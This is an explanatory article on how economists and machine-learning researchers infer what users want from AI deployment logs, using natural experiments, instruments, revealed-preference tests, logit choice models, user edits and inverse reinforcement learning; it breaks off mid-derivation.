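# Inferring what users want from naturally varying conditions in AI usage logs

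## What do AI usage logs record, and why do changing conditions matter?

A deployment log is an AI service's record of real use. It contains the prompts people type, the answers they get, what they do next, and the model version, price, delay and time of each exchange. Economists and machine-learning researchers search these logs for evidence of what users value. This is difficult because logs mix the effects of users' goals with the effects of their conditions, meaning everything else in their situation that affects their options or results. Someone who stops using an assistant may dislike its answers, or may have faced a higher price, a slower server or a new model. When conditions change for reasons unrelated to what users want, the change can help distinguish these explanations.

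### One conversation, field by field

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The log records the prompt, the answer, the time, and the model the person picked from a menu. It also records the exact version of that model, which can change while the name in the menu stays the same, how long the answer took to arrive and, on a paid service, the price. Finally, it records what the person does next, such as regenerating the answer, editing the prompt and sending it again, copying the text, clicking a thumb up or down, or closing the window.

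Few real logs hold all of this. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the fields it keeps for each request in *Get request & usage metadata for a generation*. Many of these fields record conditions, including the time of creation, delay in milliseconds, model, provider, cost in dollars, whether the request was cancelled, and a session number that ties requests together. No field holds the text or the user's opinion of it.

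Users rarely give explicit opinions of an assistant's answers. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sampled 40,000 sessions from an assistant run by the Chinese company Tencent and found 65 explicit dislikes (0.16%), compared with 10,337 cases of a user repeating a question and 4,773 of a user rephrasing one. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 turns in Cider Chat, a coding assistant. Researchers therefore rely on what people do and write. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for feedback in the messages themselves, such as corrections or requests for clarification, and found it in more than half of users' later messages in long conversations. These signals are plentiful but harder to interpret, since a person may share an answer because it is good or because it is ridiculous.

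Researchers outside the companies have two main public logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT models in return for consent to publish their conversations. It released about a million, each with its time, model version, country and a scrambled network address. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations with 25 models, including the text, model name and language but not the times or users' votes. Both services were free, so neither log can be used to study the effect of price. It is also hard to follow one person over months. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used the scrambled addresses to link conversations in a later WildChat release, found 1.8 million addresses for 2.5 million conversations, and advises caution about any result at the level of the individual user.

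### Short answers and long ones

An operator notices that its assistant sometimes replies in two sentences and sometimes in a page, and wants to know which its users prefer. It counts how often people keep an answer, in the sense of moving on without asking again. Suppose the log looks like this (the figures are invented):

| | Short answers kept | Long answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 680 of 800 (85%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
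| Hard questions | 100 of 200 (50%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| All questions | 780 of 1,000 (78%) | 660 of 1,000 (66%) |

Users keep long answers more often on both simple and hard questions, but short answers are 12 points ahead in the bottom row. This total is misleading because simple questions mostly get short answers and are also easier to answer well. Difficulty is a confounder here, meaning that it influences both the condition a user meets (a short or long answer) and the outcome (whether the user keeps it).

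Raw comparisons of answer length in real logs give conflicting results. In the Tencent data, answers that users disliked were longer on average than those they liked (836 characters against 748). *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reports the reverse in logs from a health-coaching assistant, with 2,123 characters for highly rated messages and 1,275 for poorly rated ones. Neither comparison is evidence that length itself made users like or dislike an answer. Tencent's disliked answers also followed shorter questions (26 characters against 39), so the two sets of exchanges differed before the assistant replied.

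More data would not help. Ten billion more exchanges from the same assistant would pin down the 12-point gap to several decimal places, but it would still have the wrong sign. Economists treat this as a problem of identification. In *Identification*, Schrimpf (2025) asks whether one could learn the true value of a quantity if one knew the full distribution of the data. Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, counted over two dozen terms for technical variants of the idea, but this plain sense is enough for most purposes.

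The operator could instead compare within each row of the table, simple questions with simple ones and hard questions with hard ones. That works if difficulty is the only confounder and the log records it. No log has a field for difficulty, so somebody must judge it from the text, and other differences, such as whether the person was in a hurry, don't appear in the text. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) gives a similar case. If people doing homework get more factual answers and also use a chatbot more, factual answers will be correlated with heavy use in the log, though adding facts to a conversation about someone's relationship may not help them.

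### When length shifts for an unrelated reason

Suppose instead that engineers, to save on computing, have the software choose a short or a long style with equal probability, regardless of the question. Each style then receives equal numbers of simple and hard questions. With the same users as in the table, people keep 67.5% of the short answers and 75% of the long ones, so the comparison now correctly favours long answers. A change in conditions is exogenous when it is unrelated to the unobserved factors that affect users' behaviour. An exogenous change that nobody made for research is a natural experiment.

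Accidents usually change how likely an answer is to be short, rather than fixing its length. Suppose the service runs two groups of servers, one with a tighter cap on length, and sends each request to whichever machine is free. The cap raises the share of short answers from 80% to 90% for simple questions and from 20% to 60% for hard ones, so half of all answers are short on the ordinary servers and three quarters are on the capped ones. People keep 72% of answers from the ordinary servers and 69.75% from the capped ones. The cap therefore changed 25% of all answers from long to short and lowered the share kept by 2.25 percentage points, which means that shortening an answer reduced its chance of being kept by an average of 2.25 / 0.25 = 9 percentage points.

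The server group serves as an instrument, meaning that it shifts the condition of interest and affects the outcome only through that condition. Either requirement can fail. If the capped machines are also slower, or cut answers off in mid-sentence, part of the 9 points comes from the delay or the missing ending. The coin toss gave 7.5 points rather than 9, and both figures are correct because an instrument gives the effect only for the exchanges whose condition it changed. Four fifths of those were hard questions, where length matters more.

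Social scientists knew about these limits long before chatbots existed. *Approximating experiments*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes the classic example, Joshua Angrist's 1990 study of the US draft lottery during the Vietnam War. Officials drew birth dates at random, and men born on 195 of the 366 dates faced the draft. Angrist matched the draw with social-security records and concluded that veterans earned about 15% less than comparable men who had not served. The lottery randomized who faced the draft but not who served, because some drafted men had exemptions and other men volunteered. The estimate covers only men who served because of the draw. It also assumes that the draw affected earnings only through military service, which would be false if some men stayed in college to avoid the draft.

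Even a perfect coin toss leaves another trap open. Suppose the operator counts copied answers instead of kept ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write what happens as

Y = Y* × T

where Y is 1 if the log shows a copy, Y* is 1 if the person liked the answer, and T is 1 if they were disposed to act on their opinion. Only Y is visible. People copy facts into documents, but they rarely copy small talk however much they enjoyed it, so an answer without a copy may have been a failure or a pleasure. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or events on record differ systematically from the rest. If a long answer is more worth pasting into a document than a short one, then length changes T as well as Y*, and the operator will overrate long answers even with random assignment. Something close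 to this happened in production. Models trained to predict a thumbs-up came to favour wordy replies over clarifying questions, according to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), because users skipped the thumb on early clarifying replies and clicked it on the concrete answer that came at the end.

### A lottery on a French government website

The closest real case to the running example concerns how an answer arrives. Slow answers tend to be long answers to hard questions from strong models, so a plain correlation between waiting and satisfaction reveals little about the effect of waiting. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) avoids this problem by using data from compar:IA, a French government site where visitors put one prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In March 2026 the site began storing recent answers to save money. When a prompt came up again, the site chose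 at random whether the visitor watched a model write a new answer, which took a median of 4.3 seconds, or got a stored one in 0.3 seconds.

Whether a stored answer existed was not random, because an earlier visitor had to have asked the same thing. Chen and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same prompt, where whether an answer was replayed had almost no relation to the hour, the visitor's history or the answer's length. Being replayed cut an answer's chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points. Among 265 texts that received votes in both forms, the same text won 57% of the time when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. The design is unusually clean, but the sample is narrow. It has only 1,005 decisive votes, and 62% of the answers that could have been replays came from ten prompts, many of them questions like "What is the capital of France?"

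The site's servers also slowed down at busy times, which gave a second source of variation. Slower answers did not do detectably better or worse in the vote. But each doubling of the wait for the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 22%. An analyst with only the votes would have concluded that visitors did not mind waiting.

### Where the variation comes from

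Natural variation in AI logs has four main sources. The one most specific to AI is randomness in the model's output, which Athey and colleagues treat as a continuous series of experiments, each on one person.

| Source | Example | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | The cost of a request, which OpenRouter logs, goes up or down | Sellers may change prices because demand has changed |
| Chance in the model's output | One prompt draws a short answer today and a long one tomorrow | Long answers differ from short ones in more than length |
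| Model updates | After OpenAI's update of 27 June 2023, toxic replies in WildChat fell sharply | Everyone gets the update at once, along with whatever else happened that week |
| Outages | WildChat's GPT-4 service shut from July to October 2023 for lack of budget | People who wait for a service to return differ from people who leave |

### Three things "want" can mean

"What users want" can mean the option they pick, the result they are after, or the goal they would endorse on reflection, and these can differ. For example, a student with a calculus sheet due on Thursday is offered two answers and picks the longer one. She wants to finish the sheet and pass. Asked in a calmer week, she might say that her goal was to understand calculus and that she would have been better off with a hint.

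Logs directly record only users' choices, such as voting on an answer, copying it, picking a model from the menu, or asking again. Economists interpret choices through revealed preference, the inference that a person preferred the chosen option to the others they could have had. This inference needs care because most assistants show one answer at a time, and the log then contains no rejected alternative. Results mostly occur outside the chat, so logs include them only when users mention them. A student may get her mark on paper a week later and never report it, whereas one Cider Chat user wrote "Thanks, that fixed the build error". Logs don't record the goals users endorse on reflection, so researchers must ask people about them or infer them using further assumptions.

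The first two meanings may differ in the French votes. If visitors came for correct information, the same words served them equally well in either form, yet their picks shifted by 28 points. But text that appears at a readable pace may be easier to take in, in which case the streamed answer did give them more. Chen and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and we cannot tell from their logs which is right.

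Most published studies measure demand (how much people use at a given price or quality) or engagement (such as active days or session length). Few try to infer users' goals. Demand and engagement can be measured almost directly from the log, but inferring goals requires a model of how a person with a given goal would act, such as the logit model for single choices. Without such a model, the same act can be interpreted in opposite ways. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) lists continuing a conversation as a possible sign that the user is satisfied, while Hong and colleagues count a follow-up as a sign of dissatisfaction if it comes within 30 seconds and too soon for the user to have read the answer.

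## What can a choice between options reveal?

Inferring a preference from a choice requires some assumption about how people choose. Economists often start with the weak assumption that a person has stable tastes and picks the best option they can afford. Paul Samuelson founded revealed preference theory on this idea in 1938. His rule was that someone who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another should not, at some other time, buy the second when they could afford the first. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) surveys the tests that grew out of this rule. These tests can show that no stable preference fits a person's choices, but they do not measure preferences.

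### Choices that contradict each other

Suppose an AI service gives each user 10 credits a week to spend on quick answers and on research runs, in which the assistant searches the web for several minutes. In the first week a quick answer costs 1 credit and a research run costs 2, and one user buys two quick answers and four runs. In the second week the prices swap, and she buys four quick answers and two runs. The table gives the cost of each bundle in credits.

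| | 2 quick answers, 4 runs | 4 quick answers, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 (quick answer 1, run 2) | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| Week 2 (quick answer 2, run 1) | 8 (not bought) | 10 (bought) |

In week 1 she chose the first bundle when she could have had the second with 2 credits left over, so she must have preferred the first. In week 2 she chose the second bundle when she could have had the first with 2 credits left over. Utility is a number for how much a person values an option compared with others, and no stable utility fits both weeks.

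In 1967 Sydney Afriat extended this reasoning to any finite list of prices and purchases. He proved that, for a person who would always like a little more of something, some stable utility function fits the list if and only if the list contains no contradictory loop of any length. A loop is contradictory if a chain of choices reveals that the person ranks bundle x at least as high as bundle y, yet they buy y when x would have cost less. Hal Varian published a fast way to check for such loops in 1982.

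The theorem also has an algebraic form. For each purchase t there must be a utility level U_t and a positive number λ_t, the value of one more credit, such that for every other purchase s

U_s − U_t ≤ λ_t × (cost of bundle s at the prices of t − cost of bundle t at the prices of t)

For the first week this gives U_2 − U_1 ≤ −2λ_1, so the first bundle must have the higher utility. For the second week it gives U_1 − U_2 ≤ −2λ_2, so the second bundle must have the higher utility, which contradicts the first result.

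The test works only because the two budgets cross, so that each week allowed some bundles that the other did not. If both prices had doubled, every bundle affordable at the high prices would also be affordable at the low ones, but nobody who spent all 10 credits at the low prices could afford the same bundle at the high ones. The choices could then reveal a preference in only one direction, so no pair of purchases could form a loop. A rise in one price is hardly more useful. If only research runs become more expensive, the budgets meet where all the credits go on quick answers, and the only contradictory pattern is to buy no runs when they are cheap and some when they are expensive.

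A test can be weak even when the budgets cross. If the user had divided her credits at random each week, she would have contradicted herself only one time in nine, so passing would have been little evidence of consistent tastes. Demuynck and Hjertstrand recommend comparing the share of real people who pass with the share of random choosers who would. They also describe an index that measures how serious a contradiction is by how much every budget must shrink, in the same proportion, before the contradiction disappears. The user in the example scores 0.8, so she could have been as well off with four fifths of her credits.

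The assumption of stable tastes is a bigger problem for usage logs. The user may have had a report due in the first week and small errands in the second, which would make her purchases sensible. One way to deal with this is to treat needs missing from the log as random.

### From certain choices to probable ones

Discrete-choice models give the probability that a person picks each of several distinct options. In the most common kind, option j has utility V_j + ε_j, where V_j is the part the analyst can explain and ε_j is everything else, such as mood, a deadline or a lapse of attention. The person picks the option with the highest utility. Daniel McFadden, who published the standard version in 1974, recalls in Access Magazine that he drew on work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. Duncan Luce had proposed in 1959 that people pick each option with probability proportional to its value.

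McFadden's version, the logit model, assumes that the ε terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a value below e is exp(−exp(−e)). Suppose option j happens to draw the value e. It wins if every other option k draws less than V_j − V_k + e. Multiplying those chances together, averaging over all values of e and substituting t = exp(−e) leaves a simple integral:

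P(j) = ∫ exp(−tS) dt = 1/S, where t runs from zero to infinity and S = Σ_k exp(V_k − V_j)

Multiplying top and bottom by exp(V_j) gives the usual form:

P(j) = exp(V_j) / Σ_k exp(V_k)

The sum covers every option in the choice set, meaning the options the person had, or was aware of. If two options have V values of 1 and 0, the person picks the first 73% of the time.

Adding 5 to every V doesn't change the result of this formula, so choices reveal only differences in utility. As the econometrics textbook chapter *25 Multiple Choice* explains, analysts therefore set one option's value to zero and measure the others against it. The unit of measurement is also arbitrary, because if the noise is σ times larger, the formula contains V/σ in place of V, and we can't separate V from σ using the log. Suppose one group of users picks the better of two models 73% of the time and another group picks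 it 62% of the time. The second group may care half as much about the difference, or it may care equally and choose twice as erratically. Ratios of utility differences within one group avoid this problem because σ cancels, which is one reason economists often measure other preferences relative to price.

The model can also forecast demand for an option that nobody has used, if V depends on measurable features such as cost and travel time. McFadden tried this before the San Francisco Bay Area opened its BART rail system. According to Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden*, the official forecast was that 15% of people would use it, McFadden's forecast was 6.3%, and the actual figure was 6.2%.

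With two options the logit formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

Machine-learning researchers call this the Bradley-Terry model and use it to train reward models, which score an assistant's answers. Annotators pick the better of two answers, and training adjusts the scores until the formula fits their picks. If 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, A's score should be ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than B's. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces this practice to Luce's rule. The formula also implies that preferences are transitive, so someone who favours A over B and B over C will usually favour A over C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that real preferences are not always transitive.

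### When an option disappears

Suppose three models account for 50%, 30% and 20% of use on a service, and the operator withdraws the first. In the logit formula, the ratio of any two options' probabilities depends only on those two options, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. The remaining models therefore keep their ratio of 3 to 2, and their forecast shares are 60% and 40%.

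The model gives absurd results when some options are near-copies of each other. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* presents the standard example. Travellers choose between a car and a bus that take equally long, and each gets half of the trips. If the bus company paints some buses red and others blue, the model treats them as separate options and predicts that the car's share will fall from a half to a third, although nothing travellers care about has changed.

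The same flaw can make a reward model prefer the less popular answer. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) generated terse and fuller answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. They used GPT-4 to simulate annotators who chose a fuller answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs with one answer of each kind scored the fuller answers higher. When each set contained one terse answer and three fuller ones, the annotators still favoured the fuller kind, but the reward model tended to score the terse answers higher and did worse than random guessing on new pairs. The 70% was now split among three similar answers, about 23% each, so the terse answer, at 30%, was chosen more often than any other single answer. The experiment used one question and simulated annotators, but the arithmetic applies wherever a choice set contains near-duplicates, as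 in logs of people choosing among several regenerated answers.

Nested logit deals with this by grouping similar options. Greene, in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, splits each option's utility into a part for its group and a part for the option itself, so that options in the same group share some of their noise. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how distinct the options within a group are. When λ is 1, the model reduces to ordinary logit, and when it is near 0, the options within a group are almost perfect substitutes.

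Suppose the first two models are good at code and the third is good at prose. After the first is removed, the ratio of the second model's share to the third's is 4 × 0.375^λ, where 4 is the original ratio of the coding models' combined share to the third model's (80 to 20) and 0.375 is the second model's original share of the coding group.

| λ | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary logit) | 60% | 40% |
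| 0.5 | 71% | 29% |
| Close to 0 | 80% | 20% |

Mixed logit applies the logit formula to each person but lets V differ between people, then averages the results. The *NLOGIT student manual*, written for a statistics program, credits the approach to McFadden and Kenneth Train. Suppose half of the users choose the three models 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, and the other half 30%, 35% and 35%. The totals are again 50%, 30% and 20%. When the first model disappears, each half follows the logit rule, so the second model gets 83% of one half's use and 50% of the other's. Overall it gets 67%, more than the 60% that ordinary logit predicts, because most of the first model's use came from the half that prefers the second model to the third.

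All these versions fit the original shares of 50%, 30% and 20% perfectly, so an analyst who has only total shares cannot tell them apart while the menu stays the same, however long the period is. That analyst needs the menu to vary, for example because a model disappears or a new one arrives. A change in one option's speed or price can also work, since ordinary logit predicts that the users it loses will spread over the other options in proportion to their shares. In each case the change must be exogenous. If the operator withdraws a model because programmers have already started to leave it, the new shares partly reflect that earlier departure.

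A single withdrawal may still not separate nested from mixed logit, because either could produce a split of 67% to 33%. Following the same people over time helps, even if the menu never changes, but it requires a log that links each person's choices, which WildChat does poorly. In mixed logit, each person's tastes persist, so someone who has often picked the second model is likely to pick it again, and especially likely to switch to it if the first is withdrawn. In a simple nested logit, everyone has the same V and the noise is drawn afresh for each choice, so a person's past choices don't help predict the next one. This is also true of ordinary logit, so distinguishing nested from ordinary logit still requires a change in the options.

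### Five responses to an answer

When an assistant shows a single answer, the user chooses whether to accept, edit or regenerate it, switch to another model, or leave. Suppose that after 1,000 answers, users accept 600, edit 200, regenerate 100, switch models 20 times and leave 80 times. If the utility of leaving is set to zero, a logit model gives utilities of 2.01 for accepting, 0.92 for editing, 0.22 for regenerating and −1.39 for switching.

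These numbers rate the actions, including the effort they take, and are weak evidence about the quality of the answers. Switching may score badly because the menu is two clicks away. Users who regenerate have not seen the next answer, so the click shows that they expected another attempt to be worth the wait, even if the first answer was fairly good. Regenerating and switching are also close substitutes, because both request a different answer. If the operator removed the switch button, most of those 20 users would probably regenerate instead of spreading over the other four actions in proportion to their current shares, so the two belong in one group of a nested model.

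Leaving is the hardest action to interpret. A person who closes the window may have got what they needed or given up, and leaving often looks the same in a log as accepting the response. Leaving also depends on what the person expects from the rest of the conversation, so interpreting it requires a model of choices over many steps.

The analyst can learn about the answers themselves by letting the utilities depend on features such as length or delay and looking at how users' actions change when those features change for unrelated reasons. In the coin-toss example from the previous section, users kept 67.5% of short answers and 75% of long ones. In a logit model where users either keep the answer or ask again, the longer style raises the relative utility of keeping the answer by ln(0.75/0.25) − ln(0.675/0.325) = 0.37.

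### Edits as choices with a cost

Edits are more informative than most actions because the log can show both the original text and the version the user wanted. Editing also takes effort. If that effort reduces a user's utility by k units per changed word, then changing 20 words shows that the new text was worth at least 20 × k units more to them than the old one. An unedited answer shows only that no improvement seemed worth the effort.

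*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system built on this idea. The system measures the user's effort by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens (words or pieces of words) that turns the assistant's draft into the user's revision. Gao and colleagues chose edits because users of a real assistant rarely compare two answers side by side but often revise a draft before using it.

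CIPHER works without retraining the language model. When a user makes a substantial edit, it prompts the model to describe a preference that would explain the changes, such as a liking for bullet points. It stores the description with the document it came from. When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier ones, combines their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. Users can read and correct these descriptions, which is harder to do with a numerical reward model.

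Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summaries and emails, with GPT-4 simulating a user whose hidden preferences depended on the type of document. For Wikipedia pages, for example, the assigned preference was for brief bullet points with parallel structure. CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. But editing took the simulated user no effort. When asked to edit, GPT-4 changed every answer, even those that already matched its assigned preferences, so the researchers had it first decide whether an edit was needed. Real users probably leave many small faults uncorrected, and a system that treats an unedited answer as approved will draw wrong conclusions about what they want.

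*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that one edit provides three kinds of training data. The edited text is an example to imitate, the pair of texts is a preference for the new version over the old, and the edit distance is a quantity to reduce. The paper also shows that edits follow the Bradley-Terry model if, for any two versions of an answer, the ratio of how often users would change the first into the second to how often they would do the reverse equals the ratio of the two versions' probabilities under the ideal assistant. The ideal assistant is the one that best balances keeping edits small against staying close to the original model.

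Effort cancels out of that ratio only if it is the same in both directions. It often isn't, because deleting a paragraph takes a second and writing one takes minutes. Users will then shorten long answers more readily than they lengthen short ones, and a model trained on the edits may overestimate their preference for brevity, since they are partly avoiding typing. Edit distance does not correct for this because it counts insertions and deletions equally.

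Misra and colleagues tested several training methods, again with simulated users. There were two kinds of users, both with the same hidden tastes. Thorough editors fixed everything that conflicted with those tastes, while partial editors fixed only a random selection of the conflicts. The table shows how much editing a thorough editor had to do after training, measured as edit distance divided by the length of the answer.

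| Training method | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, partial editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, partial editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited text to the original | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Learn during use which trained version to pick | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

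Imitation worked well on summaries when the editors were thorough, but hardly at all when they made only some of the changes they wanted. This makes sense if a partial edit shows the direction a user wants to go but not where they would stop. Treating the edit as a preference should then be safer, since it assumes only that the new text is better than the old. The results support this for emails. On thoroughly edited summaries, however, the preference method did worse than no training, partly because models trained this way tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Neither study involved human editors, so it is still unclear how much real people's edits reveal about their tastes.

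### Options the user never noticed

All these methods require the analyst to know the choice set. Logs usually record what a person did but not what they saw, and a user cannot reject a feature they never noticed. Suppose users regenerate 10% of poor answers. Perhaps everyone knows about the button and seldom wants it. Or perhaps only a quarter of users have noticed it, and they press it 40% of the time. A logit model that assumes everyone knows gives regenerating a utility of −2.2 relative to keeping the answer, while the true figure among those who know would be −0.4. The log fits both stories because it shows only the product of the two probabilities:

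P(use) = P(notice) × P(use, given notice)

Restricting the analysis to people who have pressed the button before guarantees that they know about it, but it selects the people who like it most. A better approach is to find something that changes whether people notice the button without changing its value to them. A redesign made for unrelated reasons that moves the button from a submenu to the main screen might work. This is imperfect because the move also saves a click and may look like a recommendation.

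Revealed preference tests have the same weakness. Demuynck and Hjertstrand cite 2018 work by Demuynck and Christian Seel that adapts the tests to people who consider only some of their options. The adapted tests need some restriction on what people overlook, because otherwise an analyst could explain away every contradiction by assuming the person hadn't noticed the rejected option.

Default settings make the problem serious for model menus. Suppose the first model is the default in the earlier example, where three models hold 50%, 30% and 20% of a service's use, and 40 of that model's 50 percentage points come from people who have never opened the menu. The operator withdraws it and makes the third model the new default. Those 40 points move to the third model automatically. The other 10 split as ordinary logit predicts, with 6 going to the second model and 4 to the third. The second model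 then has 36% of use and the third has 64%, although the second is still more popular among people who choose a model themselves.

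## When do changing conditions pin down a goal pursued over many steps?

Many choices in a conversation are steps towards something else, so they depend on what the user expects to happen next. Suppose an assistant drafts a letter with one clumsy paragraph. The user can ask for a revision, which succeeds with probability p, or fix the paragraph by hand, which always works. Let B be the value of good text to the user, and let d be their net dislike of manual work, meaning the effort of a manual fix minus the effort of asking. Asking saves d but loses B with probability 1 − p. In a logit model, therefore,

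log-odds of asking = d − (1 − p)B

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the number of users who ask divided by the number who fix the text themselves.

Suppose 73% of users ask when p is 0.8, a log-odds of 1. This fits users who don't care about the text (B = 0) and mildly dislike manual work (d = 1). It also fits users who care a lot about the text (B = 5) and dislike manual work more (d = 2), since 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. Every other pair with d = 1 + 0.2B fits too, however many users the log contains.

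These users would behave differently from one another if revisions got worse. At p = 0.4, users with B = 0 would still ask 73% of the time, and users with B = 5 would ask 27% of the time. Suppose a fault unrelated to anyone's goals lowers p to 0.4, and half of the users ask. The log-odds of asking are then 0, so d = 0.6B. Combined with d = 1 + 0.2B from before the fault, this gives B = 2.5 and d = 1.5.

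Data from a third success rate would test this answer. At p = 0.6 the model predicts log-odds of 0.5, so 62% of users should ask. A clearly different observed figure would mean some part of the model is wrong, for example because users' goals changed along with the service.

### Users may not know the odds

Users respond to the success rate they expect, which may differ from the real one. If nobody notices the fault, 73% of users will keep asking. An analyst who puts p = 0.4 into the formula will then conclude that B = 0 and that users don't care about good text.

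Partial awareness is harder to detect. The log-odds fell by 1, and in the model that fall equals B times the drop in p that users perceived. A small perceived drop and a strong desire for good text therefore produce the same behaviour as a large perceived drop and a weaker desire. Each row of this table fits both the 73% and the 50%:

| Success rate users expect after the fault | B | d |
|---|---|---|
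| 0.4 (correct) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 3 |

The test with a third success rate may not help. If users always perceive half of any drop, they will expect 0.7 when p is 0.6, and 62% of them will ask, the same share predicted by the model that assumes users have correct beliefs.

Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust (2026) call this a strong assumption in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the methods in this section. They add that newer methods, which never estimate the probabilities explicitly, still make the assumption implicitly.

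An analyst who already knows what people want can use the same trade-off to infer their beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server cares only about winning the game. They then inferred what players believed about their chances from the directions of their serves, and attributed poor choices to distorted beliefs. Users of an assistant have no goal that obvious, so an operator could instead ask a sample of users how often they expect a revision to work, and use their answers in place of the true p.

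### When a user can try again

The formula above assumes that a user gets one attempt, but someone whose revision fails can usually ask again. Researchers model repeated attempts as a Markov decision problem. It consists of a set of states (here, bad text and good text), a set of actions, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a) for taking a in s, and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The next state may depend only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

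Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from a policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best policy given a reward. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain why the reward is useful even when the policy is known. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when their circumstances change, so a model of their old decisions gives bad forecasts. An operator that had only learned to imitate its users would have predicted that 73% would still ask after the fault.

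The standard model applies the logit formula at every step, but replaces the utility of an option with Q(s, a), which includes what the action leads to:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The sum runs over the possible next states. The value function V measures how good a state is, given everything the person may do from there. It equals the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all actions.

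Suppose that users can retry the revision as often as they like, that they don't discount the future, and that the task ends once the text is good. Let h be the effort of a manual fix and c the effort of asking. From the second equation, the value of having bad text is B − h − ln(share who fix by hand). A failed revision therefore costs the user h + ln(share who fix by hand), and this replaces B in the original formula:

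log-odds of asking = h − c − (1 − p) × (h + ln(share who fix by hand))

The shares of 73% and 50% now imply that h = 2.88 and c = 1.57. The loss from a failed revision rises from about 1.6 before the fault to about 2.2 after it, because the next attempt is less promising. B, the value of good text, no longer affects any choice, because everyone in this model ends up with good text. The analyst can therefore learn nothing about B from these two percentages if users get many attempts, but could learn a lot from them if users got only one. To estimate B when users get many attempts, the analyst would need to see some of them give up.

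### One policy fits every value function

Cao and colleagues proved how much a single set of conditions leaves open. Take any policy that gives every action some chance, and any value function v at all. Exactly one reward function produces both:

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

So an analyst with unlimited data on behaviour can still assign any value to any state and find a reward to match. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward function contains n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

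An analyst can move reward between steps without changing behaviour. Suppose we give users a bonus for arriving at good text and take the same amount away, adjusted for discounting, when they leave it. The bonuses and deductions then add up to an amount that depends only on where the user started, which no later action can change. Ng, Harada and Russell described this kind of change in 1999 and called it reward shaping.

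Setting v to zero everywhere gives r = ln π, so the reward for an action is the logarithm of how often people take it. This describes a user whose only goal is to behave as they already do. Rawat and Rust use this reward as a warning, because it fits any log perfectly but can give badly wrong predictions of what happens when conditions change.

### What a second condition adds

Cao and colleagues then showed that two conditions are usually enough. Suppose two people have the same reward function but face different transition probabilities or discount the future at different rates. If their situations differ in the right way, at most one reward function fits both people's behaviour, apart from a constant added to every reward. The constant doesn't matter because it affects all actions equally.

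They call a pair of situations that differ in the right way "value-distinguishing". To state the condition, let w and w̃ be any two functions that assign a number to each state, and write T̃ and γ̃ for the transition probabilities and discount factor of the second situation. The pair is value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for every state and action only when w or w̃ is constant. The left side is a change to the reward that leaves behaviour the same in the first situation, and the right side is one that leaves it the same in the second. The condition therefore rules out any change to the reward, other than a constant, that would go unnoticed in both.

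The revision example passes. A manual fix works equally well before and after the fault, and good text stays good, so the equation forces w and w̃ to be the same function. A request succeeds with probability 0.8 before the fault and 0.4 after it, so the equation for asking becomes

γ × (0.8 − 0.4) × (w(good) − w(bad)) = 0

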